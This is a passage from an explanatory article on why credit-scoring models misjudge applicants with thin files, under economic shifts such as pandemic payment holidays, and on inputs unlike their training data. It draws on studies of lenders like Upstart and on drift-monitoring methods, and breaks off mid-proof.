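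The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, or 7 percent lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, or 9 percent lower. These percentages understate the gaps because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's improvement over random guessing was about 16 percent smaller for minority applicants and 22 percent smaller for low-income applicants.

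People whom mortgage lenders turned down have no mortgage outcomes to study, so Blattner and Nelson included them by looking at their other debts. They treated someone as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked the person's credit file and no new mortgage appeared over the next three quarters. They counted a default if that person then fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. About nine in ten rejected applicants had some kind of credit account to follow.

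The researchers could check this substitute against actual mortgages for approved applicants. Of those who fell 90 days behind on other debts, 42 percent also became delinquent on their mortgage, compared with about 4 percent of everyone else. But the substitute caught only 35 percent of mortgage delinquencies. It also can't show how a rejected applicant would have coped with a mortgage payment on top of her other bills, and it counts people who changed their minds about buying a house as rejected. The gaps between groups stayed similar when the researchers moved the threshold to 60 or 120 days, so the exact definition of default probably doesn't explain them.

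### Why more cases didn't close the gap

If minority borrowers were underrepresented in the training data, or if a single model for everyone missed patterns specific to them, a lender could fix the problem without collecting more information about each applicant. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building models with data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9 percent of whom were minorities. They tried training a separate model for each group and reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. The table shows the AUC of their best models, which used boosted decision trees.

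| Training method | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| Reweighted data | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

Neither remedy made a meaningful difference, which is unsurprising because the data already contained roughly 84,000 minority applicants, plenty to learn from. The result doesn't carry over to a group of 200 borrowers, where having too few cases may well be a serious problem in addition to thin files.

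The table also qualifies the paper's claim that better prediction technology can't fix the noise. On the same test data, VantageScore had an AUC of 0.774 for minority applicants and 0.829 for the others. The tree-based model thus ranked minority applicants better than VantageScore ranked everyone else. Some of that advantage may come from training on mortgage applicants, but it suggests that better models can help people with poor files. Those models help other people about as much, so the gap remains.

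Differences in the content of applicants' files explained much of the gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as other applicants to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file according to thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. They then calculated how large the gap would be if the score worked equally well for both groups within each type and only the mix of types differed. The difference in mix accounted for 46 percent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

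Half the gap cannot be attributed to thin files alone, because the calculation also includes past defaults. About 24 percent of minority applicants had both a thin file and a severe past default, compared with 11 percent of other applicants, and scores predict poorly for people with both. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner points out that a single default several years ago may not help a lender much in predicting the future. The study's definition of "thin" is also broad, covering anyone with fewer than nine accounts in their lifetime or less than ten years of history.

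The rest of the gap was largest among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main bureaus, but adding data on payday loans left the gap unchanged. Another possible explanation is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, so their first default more often follows a shock that no one could have predicted from a credit file. The researchers found only suggestive evidence for this.

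### Wrong refusals from a score that is right on average

A noisy score can be too high as often as it is too low and still keep good borrowers out. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a mortgage lender, the score is the applicant's true creditworthiness plus a random error that averages zero. The lender knows how large these errors tend to be, so it combines the score with the average for the applicant's group:

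estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error, so a noisier score gets a smaller weight. Their full model adds the lender's other information in the same way.

Suppose creditworthiness runs from 0 to 100, the lender approves anyone it estimates at 50 or above, and the average in an applicant's group is 40. Her true value is 60, and so is her score. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance among applicants, the weight on her score, w, is 0.8 and the lender's estimate is 56, so it approves her. If the error has twice the variance of the applicants, w is one-third and the estimate is about 47, so the lender refuses her. She would then need a score of 70 to get the loan. The lender has made the best use of what it knows, and its estimates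 are right on average across the group, but good applicants can't distinguish themselves from the rest.

In a group whose average is above the cut-off, the same arithmetic helps weak applicants. A lender that took every noisy score at face value would still refuse some good applicants whose scores happened to be too low. It would also lose money on its approvals, because some high scores are partly luck, so the people it approved would on average be riskier than their scores suggested.

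To estimate the size of the noise, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borderline applicants are. They used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine how much banks lend in poorer areas. Shortly before an examination, banks lend more freely in those areas, making extra loans to applicants they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate of its borderline applicants is 30 percent. The borderline rate was 6.9 percent for minority borrowers, whose average rate was 5.5 percent, and 6.3 percent for other borrowers, whose average rate was 4.2 percent. The gap between the borderline and average rates shows how well lenders can tell risky applicants from safe ones, since the rates would be equal if lenders couldn't tell them apart at all. The researchers combined these figures with how steeply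 defaults fall as scores rise, and estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others.

The model implies that 9.7 percent of the minority applicants whom lenders refused were safe enough to approve, compared with 3.2 percent of other refused applicants. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise from 37 to 45 percent. This would close about half the gap with other applicants, whose approval rate is 55 percent.

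The approval rate of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, so this claim, which the paper's abstract makes about disadvantaged groups in general, isn't true of them. One likely reason is that the estimated noise in their scores is only about 1.2 times that of higher-income applicants. They also differ much less from each other in true risk, so a more precise score would distinguish less between them. The evidence on this group is also weaker, because examinations affected lending to them less reliably.

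Refusals can also keep files thin, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. For people with past credit problems, a lower score can itself cause defaults. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) studies a 14-day cut-off that affects whether a lender's check on a file counts as an additional inquiry. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Defaults didn't change among people with clean records, but rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier negative marks. Duarte and Fonseca note that a score provider that wants accurate forecasts would try to limit such defaults, but one that only wants to separate defaulters from repayers would not, because the defaults its score causes make the score look better.

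### Filling in missing fields

A standard logistic regression needs a number for every input, and a thin file leaves some inputs blank. A simple fix is to insert a typical value, such as the median from the training data. Suppose an applicant has never had a credit account, and the lender's software fills in the age of her oldest account with the median, 14 years. If the model then returns a PD of 4 percent, and each year of history lowers the log-odds of default by 0.1, entering zero years would have raised the PD to about 14 percent. The lender's choice of filler can therefore decide whether she gets the loan, though neither value reflects any evidence about how she handles credit.

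Filling blank fields with typical values also hides how little the lender knows about the applicant. If five fields are blank and the software fills each with that field's median, the completed record sits near the middle of the training data, so a later check for unusual applications will probably pass it.

It's better to add an input that records that the value is missing. Blattner and Nelson gave their models some variables of this kind, which kept only the codes for missing values. With such an input, the model can learn how people with a blank in that field have repaid. But a 19-year-old student and a 45-year-old engineer from abroad may have the same blanks, and the model will then give both an average PD that may suit neither. If nearly all the past cases were students, the engineer will get a PD for students.

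### Cash-flow and other alternative data

Lenders can supplement a thin credit file with cash-flow data, which are the deposits, bills and balances in an applicant's bank account. A newcomer with four months of credit history may have a regular salary and six months of savings. A lender would need this kind of information to tell apart the 1,000 applicants with one new card.

Blattner and Nelson's model, in which lenders also see information such as income and home equity, gives some support to the general idea. When the researchers removed everything except the credit score, wrong refusals rose from 6.2 to 12.6 percent of refused low-income applicants. But extra data help only if they add information that the lender doesn't already have. The payday-loan records may have failed to narrow the gap because people who use payday loans tend to be behind on their ordinary debts as well, so the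 main credit file already shows their difficulties.

Recent research mostly examines what happens after lenders adopt alternative data. *Screening with Price and Data*, a working paper from December 2025, models an online lender that uses such data and is calibrated to match the lender's AUC, interest rate, approval rate and default rate. In the model, better data can raise the default rate because the lender can profitably serve groups of applicants with lower average quality. A rise in defaults after a lender adds cash-flow data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the data don't work, and a fall might only mean that the lender has stopped lending to difficult cases. These model results don't establish how well bank transactions predict default for people with thin files.

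Applicants' own writing is becoming a less reliable substitute for recorded history. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) finds that language models such as ChatGPT improve the writing and perceived quality of loan applications on an online credit platform, but that using ChatGPT reduces the applications' soft information, the clues about a borrower that don't appear as figures. Bank transactions seem more reliable, because faking a year of salary payments is harder than improving the writing in an application.

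A lender that starts collecting bank data today has none for its past borrowers, so adding this input also recreates the shortage of cases. Before relying on the data, the lender should compare predictions with and without it for thin-file applicants alone, because an improvement in overall AUC could come entirely from people who already had detailed credit files.

### When lenders share the same blind spots

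A wrong refusal matters less if the next lender approves the applicant. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only about 3 good applicants in 10,000 will be refused by all five. If all five misjudge the same people, 2,000 in 10,000 will be, even though each lender is just as accurate. Thin files make this overlap likely, because lenders that order the same sparse report lack the same information.

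Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, work out what overlapping errors do to a credit market. In their theoretical model each borrower is either good or bad, and also has an opacity ω between 0 and 1, which is how hard it is for lenders to tell. A lender chooses a precision α, also between 0 and 1, and pays more for higher precision. It recognises a good borrower as good if

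ω < β + α(1 − β)

where β is a fixed number that determines whether lenders lean towards wrong approvals or wrong refusals. With β at 0.5, a lender with a precision of 0.2 recognises good borrowers up to an opacity of 0.6, and one with a precision of 0.6 recognises them up to 0.8. A good borrower at 0.7 fails the cruder screening and passes the better one, while a good borrower at 0.9 fails both. A similar rule applies to bad borrowers. Errors are therefore nested, in that a more precise lender never misjudges anyone whom a less precise lender gets right.

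Borrowers try the cheapest lenders first and move on to more expensive ones after each refusal. The market then splits into three parts. Lenders with basic screening charge a uniform low rate and serve borrowers who are easy to assess. Others invest in better screening and charge higher rates, which rise the harder a borrower is to assess. The last group doesn't screen at all and lends to anyone at a very high rate. The good borrowers who are hardest to recognise end up with these lenders, so they do get credit, but at a rate that also covers losses on bad borrowers.

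The same economists published a working paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in October 2026. According to Market Business News, it compares overlapping errors with independent ones while holding accuracy at each level of precision constant. Independent errors produce a fairly smooth range of rates, while overlapping errors produce the three-way split. With overlap, rates can be lower at a given level of screening skill, but the average borrower may pay more because more lending moves to the expensive parts of the market.

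This result comes from a model that uses no data on actual loans and leaves out collateral and regulation, among other things. Perfect nesting is also an extreme assumption, because real lenders use different models and some know their customers personally. The practical lesson still seems sound. A lender or regulator that looks only at each model's accuracy can't see whether the same people fail every time, and buying from different vendors won't help much if the models all use the same credit file.

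New technology can help or hurt the most opaque borrowers, depending on whom it makes easier to assess. Farboodi and colleagues consider new lenders that arrive after existing ones have committed to their technology. If AI makes the most opaque borrowers cheaper to screen, the new lenders take customers from lenders that don't screen, which then cut their rates to keep lending. They model open banking, which makes customers' bank data available to competing lenders, as cheaper screening of relatively transparent borrowers. The most opaque borrowers gain if this covers only the most transparent people, but lose if it covers a wider range that still excludes them. A newcomer to a country whose only useful records are in a foreign bank could therefore pay more for a loan because lenders can assess other people's accounts more easily.

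## Economic conditions that changed after training

A lender's model can misjudge applicants even when the lender has thousands of relevant past cases and detailed records for every applicant, because conditions can change after the borrowers in its data repaid or defaulted. The model's weights reflect how records were related to repayment at that time. If a recession, a new law or a change in borrowers' habits alters that relationship, the weights stay the same until someone refits the model. The applicants it misjudges may look no different from past borrowers.

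### How payment holidays changed the meaning of a clean record

During the Covid-19 pandemic, lenders granted many payment holidays, which are agreements that let a borrower skip payments for a few months. In the United States, the CARES Act of March 2020 required lenders to keep reporting these accounts as up to date if they had been up to date before the agreement. This protected people who had lost their jobs, but it also meant that missed payments, one of the strongest warning signs in a credit file, often weren't recorded. Unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, yet the share of American credit card debt recorded as delinquent fell over the year.

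A hypothetical lender has 10,000 customers. In a normal year, 1,000 of them have trouble paying. All 1,000 show a late payment, and 30 percent of them default. The other 9,000 have clean records, and 3 percent of them default. The lender's model has learned both rates correctly. Then the number of people in trouble doubles to 2,000, but 1,600 of them take payment holidays and keep their clean records. If people in trouble still default at 30 percent and everyone else at 3 percent, the figures change as follows.

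| | Normal year | During payment holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in trouble | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Customers with a recorded late payment | 1,000 | 400 |
| Default rate among clean records | 3% | 7.5% |
| Defaults the model predicts | 570 | 408 |
| Defaults that follow | 570 | 840 |

The model predicts that defaults will fall by 28 percent, but they rise by 47 percent. This is concept shift, because people with the same recorded inputs now default at a different rate.

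If the lender tries to fix the model by adding an input for payment holidays, it can't tell how much weight to give it, because none of its past borrowers took a holiday in similar conditions. Treating a holiday like a missed payment would be unfair to the many people who took one as a precaution.

The example also leaves out government support, which kept many strugglingborrowers from defaulting. A model could therefore be too optimistic about some borrowers and too pessimistic about others, and the balance could change within months as support payments started and stopped. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of banks reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. These were the banks' own assessments, so the figure doesn't show how large the errors were or whether simpler models performed better.

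Payment holidays can also distort a lender's next model. A borrower who skipped six payments by agreement may never have been recorded as 90 days late, so the loan counts as good in the lender's records. Since lenders wait 18 to 24 months to observe a loan's outcome, loans from early 2020 would have entered training data around 2022, when the holidays were over and similar borrowers had to pay.

### A Chinese lender before and after new rules

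In November 2017 the People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, issued draft rules to restrict shadow banking (lending outside the regulated banking system). The rules cut off an important source of money for online lenders and capped their annual interest rates at 36 percent. Lenders stopped renewing credit for risky customers, and many small business owners who had relied on renewals defaulted.

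Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, used this largely unexpected change to test how well credit models perform under stress. They followed repayments until October 2018 on 343,976 personal loans that an anonymous online lender had made between May and September 2017. The lender had therefore chosen all these borrowers before the rules appeared. The lender's default rate rose by 3 percentage points by the end of December 2017 and took about a year to return to its earlier level.

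The researchers compared the lender's own machine-learning score with two logistic regressions. One used 13 inputs of the kind a bank would have, such as credit card use and past card defaults. The other added 7 inputs from phones and online shopping, such as how often the person made calls. All three had fairly poor AUCs over the whole period: 0.639 for the lender's score, 0.594 for the regression with bank data, and 0.607 for the one with all 20 inputs.

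Before the shock, the score and the regression with all 20 inputs ranked borrowers about equally well. All three models became less accurate afterwards, but the score declined the least. The researchers suggest that machine learning captures relations that a weighted sum can't, and that these matter more in a crisis. The score's advantage was also largest for people who had only recently opened a bank account, although every model ranked them less accurately than established customers.

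The comparison was uneven. The researchers tested the regressions on the same loans they had used to fit them, which inflated the regressions' measured performance, while the lender had built its score beforehand from more data. The lender had also chosen the 20 inputs, out of more than 300, for its own model. In a fairer test, the researchers fitted the regressions to data on 10,000 of the lender's customers from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on the 2017 loans. This time the score did better even before the shock, and its lead widened afterwards.

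Another test compared the default rates that each model had predicted for borrowers who defaulted in the two months on either side of the shock. The regressions' median prediction was 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points lower for those who defaulted after the shock, so slightly safer-looking people were now defaulting. This difference hardly matters in practice, since the predictions were around 24 percent. The score's predictions for the two groups didn't differ significantly.

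Some of the decline may also have causes other than the new rules. All the loans dated from the same five months, so by early 2018 the models were predicting from information up to eight months old. Rankings usually get worse as the information behind them ages, and the study had no comparison group of similar borrowers unaffected by the rules. The study is decent evidence that a machine-learning score need not lose accuracy faster in a crisis than a simple one. It doesn't show that such a score stays accurate, and it can't show how accurate the score was for people who applied after the rules changed.

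### Italian banks in the pandemic

*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) covers a bigger shock, but it may be only a limited test of AI credit scoring. It compares Italian banks that had invested in AI to assess borrowers with banks that hadn't, over 2019 and 2020. The data cover 124 banks and 170,645 companies, but only 9 of the banks used AI for this purpose at the start and 14 by the end.

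Each company in the data borrowed from at least two banks, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same company in the same quarter. This removes the effect of some companies needing more money than others. At banks without AI, companies with long relationships got worse terms in normal times but better ones in the pandemic. The change amounted to about 1.4 percent more lending and interest rates 0.09 percentage points lower. Banks with AI treated such companies much the same in both periods.

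However, the study measures how much banks lent and what they charged, not whether their scores predicted defaults, so it can't show whether AI credit scoring stayed accurate. A bank might have held back from lending to a struggling customer whether its model was excellent or bad. Government guarantees also covered many of the new loans, which made an accurate forecast of default less important to the bank. The researchers know only that a bank had invested in AI and assume that it used the technology for all its lending.

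### Upstart and the end of the stimulus

Banks use Upstart's models to make personal loans, and these models already relied on machine learning when the pandemic began. In its *UPST Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Upstart told investors that government stimulus had caused most of the loans made after the start of the pandemic to perform much better than forecast. This is a danger for later models trained on these loans, because borrowers who repaid with the help of stimulus cheques look safer than they will be without them.

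The advantage soon disappeared. In March 2022, David Chiaverini, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, downgraded Upstart's shares because pools of its 2021 loans seemed to be deteriorating faster than pools from 2018 to 2020 (S&P Global, 2022). He added that the model had not yet been through a true recession. Upstart (2023) later blamed the withdrawal of federal stimulus, which its chief executive, Dave Girouard, compared to a simulated recession for the company's borrowers.

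Chiaverini's comparison is weaker evidence of a bad model than it seems. Borrowers from 2018 to 2020 received stimulus money while repaying, so their loans are an unusually high standard for comparison. The right test is whether the 2021 loans defaulted more often than the model predicted when it priced them.

The decline in Upstart's lending is even weaker evidence that its model became less accurate. In the last quarter of 2022, its partners made 154,478 loans, and lending was down 62 percent from a year earlier. Upstart attributed its poor results partly to funding problems. The company depends on banks and investors for most of the money it lends, and investors want higher returns when interest rates rise. Lending can therefore collapse while a model's predictions remain accurate, although poor repayment can also drive investors away. Upstart said in 2022 that none of its more than 50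 lending partners had suffered meaningfully low returns since 2018, but acknowledged that loans funded by capital-market investors had been more volatile.

### A model that may have reacted too quickly

Upstart has since tried to make its model follow the economy more closely. It publishes the Upstart Macro Index, an estimate of how much economic conditions are raising or lowering defaults on its personal loans. An index of 1.25 means the economy is raising defaults 25 percent above their long-run average. Upstart regularly adjusts its models to the latest trend in the index, which changes the interest rates it charges and the share of applicants it approves. The index was between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025, according to Upstart (2026).

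This kind of adjustment suits label shift, where everyone's odds of default rise by the same factor. A single index can't correct a change that mainly affects one group, such as civil servants during a government shutdown.

In the summer of 2025 the index rose by almost 0.2 points, and the model responded by approving fewer people and charging more. The conversion rate, the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent in one quarter. On an earnings call that November, Girouard called this a "speed bump" and conceded that the model was "maybe overreacting", but he also argued that overreacting is better than underreacting (Upstart, *UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). In its results release, Upstart (2025) said the platform was performing exactly as designed, which could still mean it was overreacting if the design is too sensitive.

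Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter. At the previous quarter's conversion rate, the same number of applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans. The company arranged about $2.9 billion of loans, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and out of line with the rest of the market.

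Some of the missing loans may have had causes other than a mistaken view of risk. Applications grew by more than 30 percent in a quarter, partly because of marketing, so the new applicants may have been less likely to qualify or to accept an offer. Upstart's finance chief also pointed out that borrowers were paying off loans early. This reduces the interest that investors receive, so the company has to charge higher rates even if nobody is more likely to default. The earlier conversion rate was also new. Upstart (2025) credited improvements to its model, mainly a version it launched in May, with raising the rate from 19 to 24 percent.

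It is also hard to tell whether the model overreacted. The index fell again, but that doesn't show that the refused applicants would have repaid, and without loans they have no repayment records to check. It will take a year or two to see whether the loans that Upstart did make were priced correctly.

Paul Gu, Upstart's chief technology officer, attributed part of the volatility to sampling variance, meaning chance differences between one batch of borrowers and the next. If a lender estimates economic conditions from 400 defaults a month, chance alone will often move the count by up to 10 percent, which is enough to move an index of 1.4 by 0.14. Averaging over four months halves the noise, but a real recession then takes longer to show up. Upstart forecast that changes to its method would cut unwanted monthly swings in conversion by about half.

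Upstart can also revise the index after publishing it. In May 2026, it lowered the March figure from 1.42 to 1.37. A lender that had scaled its default estimates to the first figure would have set them nearly 4 percent too high. The error is small, but it shows that a lender has to estimate even current conditions from incomplete data.

### Zillow's forecasts of house prices

House prices can diverge from a model's predictions much faster than loan defaults can. The American property website Zillow ran a programme called Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them some months later. To make a profit, it had to predict each home's resale price. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Its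 chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far less predictable than the company had assumed.

That was a forecasting failure, but Zillow's decisions to expand quickly and to own the homes itself determined how much it cost. Weeks earlier, the company had stopped agreeing to new purchases because of a renovation backlog, and each month of delay added another month of price changes to predict. The same errors on a website that only displays estimates would have been embarrassing but much cheaper.

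Buying homes also makes a model's errors more expensive than they look in testing. Suppose a model values two identical $400,000 homes at $380,000 and $420,000, so its errors average zero. If the company offers those amounts, the first owner will probably refuse and the second will accept. The company therefore buys mostly homes it overvalued, and it overpays by more as its forecast errors grow. A sudden change in the market makes this worse, because owners may notice the change before the model's valuations reflect it.

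### Monitoring who is applying

The earliest data that a lender can check are the applications themselves. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides scores, or one of the inputs, into bands and compares each band's share of applicants now with its share when the lender built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

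Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 20, 60 and 20 percent of applicants used to fall into the low, middle and high score bands, and 35, 50 and 15 percent do now. The three terms are

0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.20) ≈ 0.084

−0.10 × ln(0.50 / 0.60) ≈ 0.018

−0.05 × ln(0.15 / 0.20) ≈ 0.014

and the PSI is about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.12 calls for a closer look. No term is ever negative, which means that changes in different bands can't cancel out. The index also stays the same if the old and new shares trade places, so the lender has to look at the bands themselves to see whether applicants have become riskier.

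The PSI is easy to compute and useful for noticing a new marketing channel or a broken data feed. It is nearly useless for detecting concept shift, because its formula doesn't include outcomes. In the payment-holiday example, the share of customers with clean records rises from 90 to 96 percent, and the share with a late payment falls from 10 to 4 percent. The resulting PSI is 0.06, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb. The shift toward clean records also suggests lower risk, although defaults are about to rise by almost half.

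The index is also poor at detecting unusual applicants. If their share of applications triples from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, the PSI is only about 0.004. A lender could calculate a separate index for a small group, but random variation would often make it signal a change when there was none. With ten bands and a large reference sample, this variation produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of new applications, which is 0.002 for 5,000 applications and 0.18 for 50. Deciding whether a particular application is unfamiliar requires different methods.

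### Looking for model failure without outcomes

Many changes in the mix of applicants do no harm, so a lender that investigates every one wastes a lot of time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitoring method meant to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model less accurate. The method doesn't need outcomes for the new cases.

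The method relies on disagreement between models that fit the training data about equally well. Where past cases are plentiful, such models tend to make the same predictions. Where cases are scarce, the data leave more freedom and the predictions can differ. The researchers build a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case, and then proceed as follows:

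1. They take a batch of past cases that the network hasn't trained on, draw many alternative sets of predictions from it, and count how often each set differs from the network's main predictions. They record the highest rate of disagreement.
2. They repeat this for many batches, which shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. When new cases arrive, they calculate the same figure and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 95 percent of the normal values.

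If nothing has changed, this threshold gives a false alarm for about one batch in twenty. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, the method detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. They report few false alarms and competitive detection rates on photographs, tissue slides, and data about heart disease and hospital patients. They mention financial decisions as a possible use but didn't test the method on them.

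A lender would face practical obstacles in using this method. It needs a network that learns by gradient descent, which rules out the decision trees that do well on credit data. Counting disagreements about a yes-or-no prediction also suits lending poorly, because a typical lending model predicts repayment for almost everyone. A randomly drawn prediction will therefore differ from the main one at about the model's predicted default rate. The alarm might go off mainly when the model already predicts more defaults, which the lender could see without it.

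A more basic problem is that no method that uses only inputs can distinguish two populations with identical inputs but different default rates. During the payment holidays, more customers would have had clean records, the type best covered by the model's training data, so the monitor's measure of disagreement would probably have fallen. The proof's assumptions have to exclude such cases. These methods may well help when new kinds of people start to apply, but to detect the effect of a change in the economy, the lender needs either outcomes or a new input that reveals hardship, such as a drop in the salary paid into an applicant's bank account.

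### Outcomes that arrive late or change their meaning

Lenders can detect concept shift from loan outcomes, but only after a delay. If a lender makes a loan on 1 January and the first payment is due on 1 February, the borrower can't be 90 days late before May. By then the lender has used the same model to make loans for another four months, and the full outcome of the first loan is still more than a year away. The lender can also watch for borrowers who miss their first payment, an earlier but rougher sign of trouble. This works best for short loans like those of the Chinese lender, where most defaults happened in the first few months. During a payment holiday, even the early signs disappear because borrowers are allowed to skip payments.

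The outcomes in a lender's records are proxies. For example, "ninety days late" stands in for "unable or unwilling to repay", and a new policy on payment holidays or debt collection can change how accurate that proxy is. If recorded defaults rise, borrowers may have become riskier, or the lender may have started counting defaults differently.

Shoeibi and colleagues compared LendingClub loans from 2013 and 2016 and found weak but stable ranking and poor calibration. They fixed their tests and thresholds in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. One test compared models trained on 2013 loans with new models trained on 2016 loans, using the same held-out loans from 2016. The new models' AUC was 0.008 to 0.016 higher, so retraining would have done little to improve the ranking. The researchers suggest trying recalibration first, though they haven't tested whether this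 leads to better decisions.

The researchers also tested whether their audit could detect a change in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default. They altered some of the 2016 outcomes using a rule based on credit scores and debt-to-income ratios, then ran the comparison again. Changes to 1.5 and 4.6 percent of outcomes didn't stand out. A change to 9.2 percent did, but it was clear only for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The set had 293,057 loans, so 4.6 percent is about 13,500. An audit that relies on ranking can therefore miss a change that affects thousands of people, even when every outcome is known.

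Comparing predicted with actual default rates is a more sensitive test when the change pushes many borrowers in the same direction. In the payment-holiday example, the model predicts that 3 percent of people with clean records will default, but the true rate is 7.5 percent. Among 400 such loans, the lender would expect 12 defaults and see about 30, far too many to be chance. A few hundred completed loans are enough, so the main drawback is waiting for them to finish. But if the change affects only a group with 50 loans, the lender would expect one or two defaults and see three or four, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance.

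## Why a model can be confident and wrong on an unfamiliar input

Comparing predicted with actual default rates takes hundreds of loans, so a lender can't use it to judge whether to trust the estimate for one unusual applicant. The estimate also doesn't show how much data supports it. Suppose a model gives each of three applicants a PD of 1 percent. The first resembles 10,000 past borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted. The second resembles 100, one of whom defaulted, and the third resembles nobody in the data. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the default rate runs from 0.8 to 1.2 percent in the first case and from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent in the second. In the third, there are no past borrowers from which to calculate an interval.

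A probability of default (PD) expresses uncertainty about whether the borrower will repay. How far the lender should trust it depends on the evidence behind it, and Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, warn that a risk score doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of data. Machine-learning researchers obscure this when they call the probability of the most likely outcome the model's "confidence", as they often do. In that sense, a model that gives a borrower a PD of 0.005 percent is 99.995 percent confident that she will repay, even if the training data contain nobody like her.

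### Extrapolation by linear models and trees

Applicant A has an income of 300,000 and is otherwise ordinary. The lender fitted a logistic regression to borrowers with incomes between 20,000 and 120,000. With A's other inputs held at ordinary values, its formula is

log-odds of default = −1 − 0.03 × income in thousands

and the PD is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

| Income | Log-odds | PD |
|---|---|---|
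| 30,000 | −1.9 | 13.0% |
| 50,000 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 120,000 | −4.6 | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | −10 | 0.005% |

The model applies the same formula to A as to everyone else. Between incomes of 120,000 and 300,000, the formula cuts the odds of default by a factor of about 220, although no past borrower had an income in that range. If risk levels off at 120,000, A's true PD is about 1 percent. The lender's data are equally consistent with risk levelling off at that point and with risk continuing to fall as the formula assumes.

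With a cut-off of 8 percent, the lender approves A either way, so the error may do no harm. It matters more if the lender uses the PD to set the size or price of the loan. On a loan of 500,000 where the lender loses half the money in a default, the expected loss is about 11 at the model's PD and about 2,500 at a PD of 1 percent. The error also matters if A actually earns 30,000 and typed an extra zero. At her true income, her PD would be 13 percent and the lender would refuse her, but the typing mistake makes her look like one of the safest applicants the lender has ever had.

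Statistical software can attach a confidence interval to the PD, but the calculation assumes that the formula has the right shape. If the average income in the data is 60,000 and the standard error of the slope is 0.003, the interval for A runs from about 0.001 to 0.019 percent. Although its upper end is 17 times its lower end, the interval still excludes 1 percent, because it allows for a slightly different slope but not for a bend in the line.

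A decision tree sorts past borrowers into groups with yes-or-no questions and gives each new applicant the default rate of their group. If the tree's highest income threshold is 110,000, everyone above it gets the same PD, here about 1.2 percent. Random forests average many trees and boosted models add them up, so their predictions also become flat once income passes the last split in every tree. A flat prediction avoids absurdly small PDs, but it is as much a guess as the straight line. If people on 300,000 live mostly on bonuses and default at a rate of 5 percent, the tree's prediction is wrong and nothing in its output shows the error.

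Applicant B, the newly arrived engineer, has a high income and four months of credit history. If every past borrower above 110,000 had at least ten years of history, the training data gave the tree no basis for separating short histories from long ones in that group, so it gives B the PD of long-established high earners. The logistic regression adds the effect of a short history to the effect of a high income, which assumes that the effect of each is the same whatever the value of the other. This assumption may be roughly right, but it can't be checked against the training data.

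### Neural networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that even a flexible model, the widely used ReLU neural network, makes high-confidence predictions far from its training data. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The switching points therefore divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear formula in each.

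The theorem concerns what happens when someone multiplies all the values in an input x by a growing number α. For almost any x, the probability that the network assigns to one of the classes approaches 1. The proof works as follows:

1. Every region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line, so it can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one for good.
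2. In that region, the score for class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed weights. Each score therefore changes at a constant rate as α grows.
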